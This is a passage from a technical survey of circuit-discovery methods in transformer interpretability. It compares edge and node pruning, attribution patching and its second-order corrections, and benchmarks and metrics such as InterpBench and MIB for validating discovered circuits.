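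Finding the edges also did not explain what they do. The researchers interpreted only a small region, in which one head attends from "and" or "or" to the preceding operand and a later head attends from the next operand back to the operator. They suggested that this pair computes the value of the expression but had not tested this with interventions.

### Cheaper masks and shortlists

Masking nodes avoids the long list of separate outputs. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) trained masks for whole blocks, heads and individual neurons at the same time. When a block's mask is zero, the program also removes every neuron inside it. On GPT-2 small, training took under 6 minutes and used 6.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 33.4 gigabytes for Edge Pruning. (They list 2,756 seconds for Edge Pruning, exactly the figure Bhaskar and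 colleagues had published, so the times may not come from the same machine.) The method also ran on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model using a single 40-gigabyte GPU.

The savings have drawbacks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the node circuit had a KL divergence of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning, although it dropped half of the MLP blocks while Edge Pruning kept them all. The node circuit also contains no edges, so it doesn't show which of the remaining nodes exchange information.

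Another way to save time is to shorten the list of edges before training. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, ranked all edges with EAP, discarded the low-scoring ones and ran Edge Pruning on the rest. This cut the time from 2,921 to 1,579 seconds at almost the same KL divergence (0.188 compared with 0.190). EAP alone lost some of the S-inhibition heads when it removed most of the edges, but the hybrid kept them because its EAP step kept more edges. They tested only IOI in GPT-2 small and did not tune the cut-off.

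The second method cannot recover an edge that the shortlist leaves out. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, measured this loss for a shortlist of 3,000 edges in GPT-2 small, ranked with a more accurate version of EAP. On a scale from 0 (every edge cut) to 1 (matching the full model), the complete shortlist scored 0.93 to 0.99 on IOI prompts, but only 0.85 to 0.92 on completing Python documentation. No circuit drawn from the shortlist was expected to score higher.

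### Tracing contributions without patching

Two methods trace contributions through an ordinary run without using gradients. Each vector in the residual stream is a sum of incoming vectors, and *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) rates an incoming vector z as more important the closer it is to the sum y. Its raw score is the size of y minus the distance between z and y, or zero if that is negative. Size and distance are both measured by adding up absolute values. For example, if (4, 0) and (0, 2) add up to (4, 2), their raw scores are 4 and 2. Dividing by the total gives them two-thirds and one-third of the importance. The algorithm starts from the final vector at the last position, works back towards the input, and keeps every edge whose importance is above a threshold.

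Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on 50 IOI prompts, about 100 times faster than the 8 minutes published for ACDC. It also needs no corrupted prompts, so they could apply it to ordinary text in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The resulting graphs include heads that are active in almost any sentence. In IOI, subtracting the results for prompts with three different names removed most of these heads.

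The method's speed depends on treating attention weights as constants, so the graph records what a head moved but not which earlier heads caused it to attend there. In the IOI circuit, the graph therefore misses how the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers, which is by changing where they attend. The method also never changes a value to test its effect, so a large contribution may not matter to the answer.

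*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) follows the output of one attention head at a time. The method treats the output's deviation from its average as the relevant part, β, and the average as the irrelevant part, γ. Fixed rules then carry both parts through the later layers. A linear layer with weights W and bias b, for instance, turns β into Wβ and γ into Wγ, then divides b between them in proportion to their sizes. When attention multiplies a query by a key, only the product of their two β parts counts as relevant, and the other products go into γ.

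The algorithm first ranks heads by their effect on the output, then ranks earlier heads by their effect on those, and then tries to remove unnecessary heads. On three tasks this took seconds, whereas ACDC often took hours, and the circuits matched those found by hand with an average score of 0.97. When the algorithm ranks heads by their effect on later heads, it uses the size of β relative to γ and ignores the sign. This helped it find negative name movers, but the ranking doesn't show whether a head helps or harms. The experiments covered only attention heads. Hsu and colleagues say the method needs no hand-made examples, but they calculated the averages for IOI from the three-name prompts that Wang and colleagues designed.

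### Learning to search

All the methods so far start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka instead trained a single policy on twelve sets of prompts from three tasks, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. At each step the policy cuts a batch of edges, cuts all the edges leaving one component, or stops. It receives a higher reward for smaller circuits and a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

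Khadka then applied the policy to seven new behaviours without further training. For choosing "he" or "she" after a name, the circuit had 628 edges and a faithfulness of 0.997. For a simple logic puzzle, it had 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of only 0.826. Brief extra training cut the second circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.920. Khadka concedes that a separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with less compute.

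In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring parts of a graph, to predict whether each edge belongs to a circuit. They trained it on 25 combinations of model and task with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. Its median score for separating circuit edges from the rest was 0.946. This fell to 0.926 when the researchers blocked all communication between edges, so most of the performance came from the features of individual edges. The models were small transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit. Ordinary language models don't come with known circuits, so it is unclear how anyone would train this predictor for them.

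### What grows with model size

| Method | Model runs for one circuit | Main demand on memory | What needs tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | one per edge | stored clean and corrupted values | threshold, metric, edge order |
| Node masks | a chosen number of training steps | values needed for gradients | size penalty, learning rate |
| Edge Pruning | a chosen number of training steps | every earlier output, kept separately | target size, learning rates |
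| Information flow routes | one per prompt | stored values from one run | threshold |
| Contextual decomposition | about one per head in each round | less than three times a normal run | heads selected per round |

The number of runs grows fastest for ACDC, because it tests every edge separately. For contextual decomposition, the number of runs grows only with the number of heads. Learned masks avoid ACDC's dependence on edge order, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that they add their own settings, including the starting values of the masks.

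Edge Pruning took 3,000 steps on GPT-2 small and 6,000 on CodeLlama-13B, but the time per step rose from about one second on one GPU to about 21 seconds on 32 GPUs. Part of the reason is that each edge carries a whole vector, which has 5,120 numbers in CodeLlama-13B. Mixing clean and corrupted values along its 3.87 million edges therefore takes about 20 billion multiplications per token, more than the roughly 13 billion needed to apply the model's own weights. In GPT-2 small, the mixing takes only about 25 million multiplications, a fifth of the number of weights. Edge Pruning trains all the masks together, so it doesn't need a separate run for each edge, but the work in each step still grows with the number of edges.

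## How do gradients replace thousands of patching runs, and when do they mislead?

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all patches from one gradient calculation, so the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of nodes or edges. A gradient measures how fast the metric would change if a value inside the network changed slightly. Multiplying a node's gradient by the change a patch would make to that node estimates the patch's effect. The estimate is accurate when the metric responds in proportion to the change, but it can be far off when the response is nonlinear.

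### The first-order estimate

Let a be a node's value on the clean prompt, a′ its value on the corrupted prompt, and δ = a′ − a. M(a) is the metric as a function of this one value, with all later nodes recomputing as usual. Taylor's theorem expands the metric around the clean value:

- M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here ∇M is the gradient at a, with one entry for each number in the node's output. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient itself changes. The exact effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a), and attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

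- estimated effect = ∇M · δ

Suppose a node outputs (1.0, 0.5) on the clean prompt and (0.2, 0.9) on the corrupted one, so δ is (−0.8, 0.4). If the gradient of the logit difference is (2, −1), the estimated change in the logit difference is 2 × (−0.8) − 1 × 0.4 = −2.0.

The procedure takes two forward passes, which are ordinary runs, and one backward pass:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every node's value.
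2. Run the clean prompt and store every node's value.
3. Start from the clean run's metric and work back through the layers, applying the chain rule at each step.

Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the weights. To reach the first layer, the pass has to compute the metric's derivative with respect to the values in between, so one pass produces all the gradients. Each node's estimate then takes only one dot product.

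A backward pass takes about twice the compute of a forward pass. On the processor assumed in the earlier estimates, scoring every neuron of Chinchilla 70B with gradients on a 1,024-token prompt therefore takes about 6 seconds, compared with 120 years for patching them one by one.

### Scoring edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Node v reads a sum of earlier outputs, so patching the edge from u to v changes v's input by exactly the change in u's output. The edge's score is therefore:

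- (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of the metric at v's input)

All edges into v use the same gradient, and all edges out of u use the same change in output, so the same three passes are enough. EAP averages the absolute scores over many prompt pairs and keeps the k highest-scoring edges. It still computes one dot product per edge, so the work grows with the number of edges, as it does in Edge Pruning, but no edge needs its own run.

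The metric can't be KL divergence from the unpatched model, which is at its minimum when nothing is patched. Its gradient there is zero, so every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as the logit difference instead.

They also compared the estimates with exact edge patches in a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and they judged the estimates to be typically about twice as large as the exact effects. Even so, ranking edges by these estimates recovered the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A ranking can be useful even when the estimated sizes are wrong, as long as the important edges still come near the top.

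### A filter before exact patching

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They sort the nodes by the absolute size of their estimated effects, then run exact patches in that order. If an unimportant node gets a high estimate, the exact patch reveals the mistake and only one run is wasted. It is more serious when an important node gets a low estimate, since the researcher may stop before reaching it.

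They therefore measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the K nodes with the largest true effects. A perfect ordering would need K passes. The main comparison used two prompt pairs on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. One pair asks for the country of a city, with Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted one. Its nodes were single neurons at each token position, which makes about 5 million nodes for a seven-token prompt. The other pair used an IOI sentence, with the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads as nodes.

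The alternatives were also designed to avoid testing every node. One patched fixed blocks of nodes together and searched the blocks with large effects, another nested small blocks inside larger ones, and a third patched random subsets and compared the results with and without each node. All three needed fewer passes than patching nodes in random order, and attribution patching needed fewer still. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages. The comparison tested how well the methods ranked nodes, not how accurate the estimated effect sizes were.

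To check how much the filter might have missed, a researcher can also set aside the top candidates, patch random subsets of the remaining nodes, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest effect among those nodes. The bound assumes that the effects of separate patches roughly add up.

### Saturation

A gradient taken where a function is flat poorly predicts how the function changes where it is steep. Suppose the metric is the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1, and a patch moves x from 6 to −6. The metric falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, so the exact effect is −0.995. The slope at 6 is only 0.00247, so the gradient estimate, the slope times the change of −12, is −0.030. Adding the second-order term, −0.177, still leaves out most of the effect.

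| Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Exact patch | −0.995 |
| First-order term | −0.030 |
| First- and second-order terms | −0.206 |
| Average of ten gradients between 6 and −6 | −0.995 |
| Five smaller steps, each with both terms | −0.991 |

The estimate also depends on which prompt is used to compute the gradient. Moving x from 6 to 0 has an exact effect of −0.498, but the estimate is −0.015. The reverse patch has an exact effect of +0.498, but the estimate is +1.5 because the sigmoid is steepest at zero. Noising and denoising estimates for a node can therefore differ greatly in size even when its exact effects are equal and opposite.

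Attention often produces this situation. A head uses the softmax function to turn its attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid of its score, so a head that attends almost entirely to one position is on the flat part of the curve. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important nodes with low estimates were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights considerably.

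The query-key correction recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched query or key, then multiplies the resulting change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The correction removes the error from the softmax immediately after the patched query or key, but still treats the rest of the network as linear.

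Integrated gradients addresses saturation anywhere in the network by averaging the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted values. If only the patched node moves, the average gradient times δ approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating a function's slope along a path gives its total change. However, every node needs its own set of runs.

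EAP-IG (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) avoids these separate runs. It scores all components at once by averaging gradients taken at points on a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). But Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that all the nodes change together along this line, which mixes interactions into the scores. EAP-IG therefore doesn't converge to the exact effect of a single patch, however many points it uses.

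### Cancellation

A node can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only +0.01, which makes the node look a tenth as important as it is.

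GradDrop, the second correction by Kramár and colleagues, repeats the backward pass once for each of the L layers. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to zero, which removes any indirect effect that passes through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by L − 1, because the pass that drops a node's own layer removes the node's direct effect as well.

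In a 12-layer version of the example, suppose the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives 1.00, dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is (1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10. The node no longer looks negligible, although the result matches the true total exactly only because of the numbers chosen here.

GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues call GradDrop combined with the query-key correction AtP\*, and recommend it mainly for single prompt pairs. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many pairs removes much of the problem. For a set of prompts, they recommend the query-key correction alone for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons.

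### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) and Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) still use two forward passes and one backward pass, but they change how the backward pass goes through certain operations. RelP takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). GIM's rules are designed to account for values that compensate for one another (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*).

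| Operation | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of the residual stream | scale held constant | scale held constant |
| Activation function in an MLP block | treated as a fixed multiplier | ordinary gradient |
| Product of two values in an MLP block | gradient halved | gradient halved |
| Attention | weights held constant | softmax flattened, gradients of products halved |

Both methods hold the scale constant because the rescaling step divides the stream by a measure of its size. Ablating one node makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains and hides part of the ablation's effect. Halving the gradient corrects for double counting when a node feeds both factors of a product. For example, if x = 3 feeds both a query of 4x and a key of 5x, their product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting x to zero removes 180, but the gradient estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360. Edin and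 colleagues concede that dividing by two is too coarse when a node affects one factor more than the other.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was also large in the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs. Like information flow routes, RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it misses how the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. Researchers also have to choose suitable rules for each type of model.

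GIM keeps the influence on attention weights and changes the gradient of the softmax. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Suppressing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other position, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing both changes the output to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that the gradient of an attention score becomes small when all the strongly attended positions contribute similarly to the output.

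During the backward pass, GIM divides the scores by a temperature of 2 before recomputing the softmax. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, this raises the third position's weight from 0.3% to 3.9%. The gradients for the first two positions become several times larger because the third position, which contributes something different, now has more weight.

In this example the ordinary gradient was right about single patches, since suppressing either score alone has almost no effect. GIM instead estimates the effect of changing several scores together. That explains a result from Zhang and Wang, who compared GIM with exact patches of single heads. On the five most important heads, GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests. In a separate test on all heads in Pythia-410M, most of which have little effect, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM may therefore be useful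 for testing whether attention scores matter jointly, but it is a poor substitute for an exact patch of an important head.

Different corrections can also lead to different circuits. Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP to six tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Of the components that appeared in either method's circuit for the same task, only 23% appeared in both. Since EAP-IG and RelP approximate somewhat different quantities, this disagreement doesn't show which one is closer to exact patching.

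### Where most of the error comes from

Taylor's theorem also gives the error of attribution patching, which is ½ δᵀHδ plus the remainder. Zhang and Wang asked whether the curvature in H comes from the patched node or from the rest of the network. For a neuron, the most obvious source is its activation function f, which would suggest a correction of ½ f″(z)δ² for an input z.

This correction made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. In three model families, the curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Most of the error therefore came from how later layers responded to the patch. This limits any correction that, like the query-key correction, repairs only the step right after the patched value.

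To include the later layers, Zhang and Wang compute the second-order term through the full network. The Hessian of a large activation vector would be too big to store, but the calculation only needs the vector Hδ. A program can obtain this Hessian-vector product (HVP) with a second backward pass:

1. Compute the gradient ∇M and keep the record of how it was calculated.
2. Take the dot product ∇M · δ, which is a single number.
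3. Differentiate that number with respect to a, which gives Hδ.
4. Add half of δ · Hδ to the first-order estimate.

On Pythia-410M, this correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. The remaining error shrinks with the cube of the patch size rather than the square, so the correction works best for small patches. For large patches it can overshoot, because the curvature may change between the clean and corrupted values.

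The multi-step form divides the patch into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each. If the curvature changes smoothly, the bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/K². In the sigmoid example, one step gave −0.206 and five steps gave −0.991.

### Tests from 124 million to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads in five model families. They took the five heads with the largest exact effects and divided the average error on these heads by the range of exact effects. The tasks were IOI, the greater-than task and factual completion. These are some of the results, with integrated gradients applied to each head separately:

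| Model and task | Attribution patching | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
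| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

The largest improvement at 8 billion parameters and above was on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, where five steps cut the error by 82%. On factual completion, they cut it by only 8% in the same model and 6% in Gemma-2-9B. The task evidently matters more than model size here. The researchers replaced one token with a random one in the factual prompts, but swapped two names in the IOI prompts.

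The overshoot appears in Pythia-410M on IOI, where the error more than doubled after one step. Five steps brought it below the original level, but about 18% remained. Integrated gradients still had an error of 18.5% at 35 points. In theory, the method should approach the exact effect as points are added, so some of this error must have a cause other than too few points.

The correction can affect which heads are included in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 belongs to the IOI circuit and has the seventh-largest exact effect, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Correcting the estimate with one HVP step raised it to 0.404 and moved the head up to 12th. Across all heads, the correction barely changed how well the estimated ranking matched the exact one. It helped mostly near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit.

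The improvement also depends on the type of node. One step reduced the typical error by 56% to 67% for neurons patched before their activation function, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons patched after it. Patches made after the activation function don't pass through its curve, and attribution patching was already accurate to within about 4% to 6% for them.

### The reliability score

The same second-order term can indicate which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

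- R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

Despite its name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. If R is close to 1, the omitted term is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. Head 11 in layer 4 had a score of 1.32. The sigmoid example has a score of 6, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable, although one HVP step doesn't repair it.

In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the heads and neurons tested. The flagged components included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Excluding the quarter of components with the smallest patches made the score much more accurate.

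One proposed workflow screens every component with attribution patching, uses the score to flag doubtful ones, and corrects only those. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this achieved 97% of the full improvement with a reported 28% of the compute. However, the score and the one-step correction use the same Hessian term, so anyone who has calculated a component's score can correct it with no extra compute. Flagging saves more when the next step is the multi-step correction or an exact patch.

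### When is a correction cheaper than a patch?

Since an exact patch takes only one forward pass, a correction that needs its own passes for every head may cost more than the experiment it is supposed to replace. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which gives the following counts for one prompt pair:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patch of every head | 1,026 | 0 |
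| Attribution patching, RelP or GIM | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution patching with query-key correction | fewer than 4 | 1 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 2 | 33 |
| EAP-IG with ten points | about 12 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients for each head, ten points | 10,240 | 10,240 |

Zhang and Wang estimate that the method in the last row would take about 25 GPU-days per task at this size, so they did not run it on the larger models. The estimate doesn't apply to EAP-IG, and it doesn't rule out exact patching of heads, which needs only a tenth as many forward passes and no backward passes.

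The HVP correction has an advantage over exact patching only if one Hessian-vector product covers many heads. Zhang and Wang describe a batched version that takes two backward passes per prompt for all components together, and they report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step form on the larger models. But a product that includes every patch also contains cross terms, which describe how the patches affect one another. Isolating each head's own term exactly would generally take a separate product for each head. The correction is therefore easier to justify for a short list of doubtful nodes, or for nodes too numerous to patch exactly, than for every head in a model.

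### Learning from a few exact patches

Guided-AP uses exact patches of some nodes to correct the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors in many nodes' estimates have the same sign on a single prompt. Guided-AP therefore patches a small sample of nodes, drawn evenly from those with low and high estimates, and adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched node. It spends the rest of its budget on exact patches of the nodes with the largest estimates.

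The median protects against a few extreme errors. If the sampled errors are −0.05, −0.03, −0.03, −0.02 and 0.40, the median is −0.03, but the mean is 0.054, which would shift most estimates in the wrong direction. The sample also has to be representative. When the researchers calculated the shift from the nodes with the largest estimates instead, the error increased in eight of nine settings.

Guided-AP ran 256 exact patches for the 14,336 neurons in each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B. Its error was 17% to 26% lower than that of a method that spent the same time only verifying the largest estimates. It also had lower error than the HVP corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested, and took one to three seconds per layer. In Qwen3-32B, with exact patches for about 1% of the neurons, Guided-AP had 14% to 18% less error than the method that only verified the largest estimates.

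The time Guided-AP saves depends on the task and the accuracy required. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, verification alone took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP to bring the average error down to 1% of the total effect. On subject-verb agreement, verification alone was faster, reaching 1% after 32 exact patches. On factual completion, Guided-AP only got the average error down to 1.2%.

A second version learns each component's average error from earlier prompts of the same task and uses it to correct estimates on later ones. For attention heads in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. But on IOI in one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a biased choice of measurements, since the method had learned mainly from cases with large estimates. Where the correction helped,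 they calculated that it would save as much computation as it required after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

### One patch at a time

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of patching a single node can miss nodes that matter. If either of two nodes is enough to produce the answer, noising each one separately has no effect, so both score zero. A filter based on these scores would discard both nodes, although noising them together would destroy the behaviour.

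The second-order terms that link different nodes contain some information about such joint effects, but Zhang and Wang note that measuring them all would take a number of Hessian-vector products proportional to the square of the number of components. EAP-IG and GIM do let several values change together, but EAP-IG moves them all along one path and GIM assumes that competing attention scores change jointly, so neither measures the effect of an arbitrary set of patches. A researcher who adds the highest-scoring nodes to a circuit still has to run the whole circuit to see whether it reproduces the behaviour.

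## How can one tell whether a discovered circuit is right?

Search algorithms and gradient methods return a circuit even when the model has no small mechanism for the behaviour, so researchers need separate evidence that the circuit is right. They can compare it with a circuit found by hand, test the same method on a model with a known circuit, or ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

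### Agreement with circuits found by hand

Comparing a discovered circuit with one found by hand usually means measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of the discovered edges that are in the hand-found circuit, and recall is the share of the hand-found circuit's edges that the method discovered. ACDC's greater-than circuit had a precision of 100%, but precision doesn't measure how much of the hand-found circuit ACDC missed.

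When the two circuits disagree, either could be wrong. A method that finds a real IOI head outside the original 26 loses precision because the original researchers overlooked that head. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore tested the reference circuits themselves. They examined six that other researchers had used as benchmarks, and set three conditions for an ideal circuit:

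- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: after the circuit is ablated, the scores of the remaining network are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge would.

To get irrelevant edges for the minimality test, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges each time.

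| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The IOI and greater-than circuits, which many comparisons use as references, failed all three tests. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits from trained models had little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

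The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, ignoring by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. A circuit passes each test unless the data show that it departs from the ideal, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues also designed looser tests that compare a circuit with randomly drawn ones. They concluded that the circuits from trained models are far from random, though they fall short of the ideal.

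### Circuits built into a model

A model compiled from a program, like the list-reversing one, has a known circuit. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that models from Tracr, the compiler used for that example, look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition (features sharing overlapping directions). A method that works on them may therefore fail on a trained model.

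InterpBench contains 86 small transformers that the researchers trained by gradient descent to contain a chosen circuit. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training combines three goals:

1. The model gives the right output when nobody intervenes.
2. Copying a circuit node's value from a run on another input changes the output in the same way as copying the corresponding value in the reference program.
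3. Copying the value of a node outside the circuit leaves the output unchanged.

An earlier training method lacked the third goal, so a model trained that way could pass every test on its circuit nodes while other nodes also computed part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues trained the main models until they met the second and third goals on all of the validation data.

They then tested five discovery methods on 16 of the models. ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons with hand-found circuits had not settled which of the two was better. EAP-IG came close to ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

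These models lack much of what makes language models hard to interpret. Each performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can separate one circuit from hundreds of others. The IOI model has only six layers with four heads each, and it contains a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. Recovering that version doesn't show whether GPT-2 small uses the proposed circuit. The benchmark is better for ruling out weak methods than for confirming a particular result in a large model.

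### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Faithfulness tests the circuit in the model it came from and needs no reference circuit. The result depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then re-tested the IOI circuit, which had kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the original study:

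| Change to the test | Measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole nodes | higher |
| Replace values with those from a corrupted prompt instead of an average | lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | lower |
| Compute the average from more three-name prompts | higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | higher |

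The combination that best matches the original hypothesis, with separate edges and specific token positions, gave a median well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Results also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference, the divisor in the calculation, is close to zero. An average near 87% therefore doesn't show that the circuit and the model behave differently on many prompts.

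A compiled model shows why no single ablation method is correct. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads requires token positions, which it receives through an edge from the input. Token positions are the same in every prompt, so patching the edge with values from a corrupted prompt changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary. Zeroing the values removes the position information, so the edge looks essential.

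ACDC scored only 0.20 on the list-reversing model when it used corrupted prompts, because the reference circuit contained the edges that matter under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used a reference that matched the ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly. They advise researchers to decide first what the task includes. For IOI, zero ablation keeps the mechanism that makes the model predict a name as the next word, whereas mean ablation leaves that mechanism out and isolates the choice between names.

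### One benchmark for many methods

Later work dealt with this sensitivity partly by standardising the test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which assigns each prompt a fixed corrupted version and evaluates every method with the same ablation. This makes scores comparable, although a different set of corrupted prompts could still favour different circuits.

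The benchmark has four tasks:

- IOI
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box
- ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Not every model is tested on every task, because there is little to explain when a model can't do the task. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the test. For IOI, this set has names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

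The benchmark defines faithfulness as:

- f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If m is 3.5 for the full network, −3.5 for the ablated network and 2.8 for the circuit, then f is (2.8 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5) = 6.3/7, or 0.9.

The value of f depends on how many edges the researcher keeps, so Mueller and colleagues measure f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and draw a curve through the results. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. A high CPR and a CMD close to zero are good.

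The following example uses five sizes and invented values for two methods:

| Share of edges kept | f, method A | f, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPR | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| CMD | 0.21 | 0.05 |

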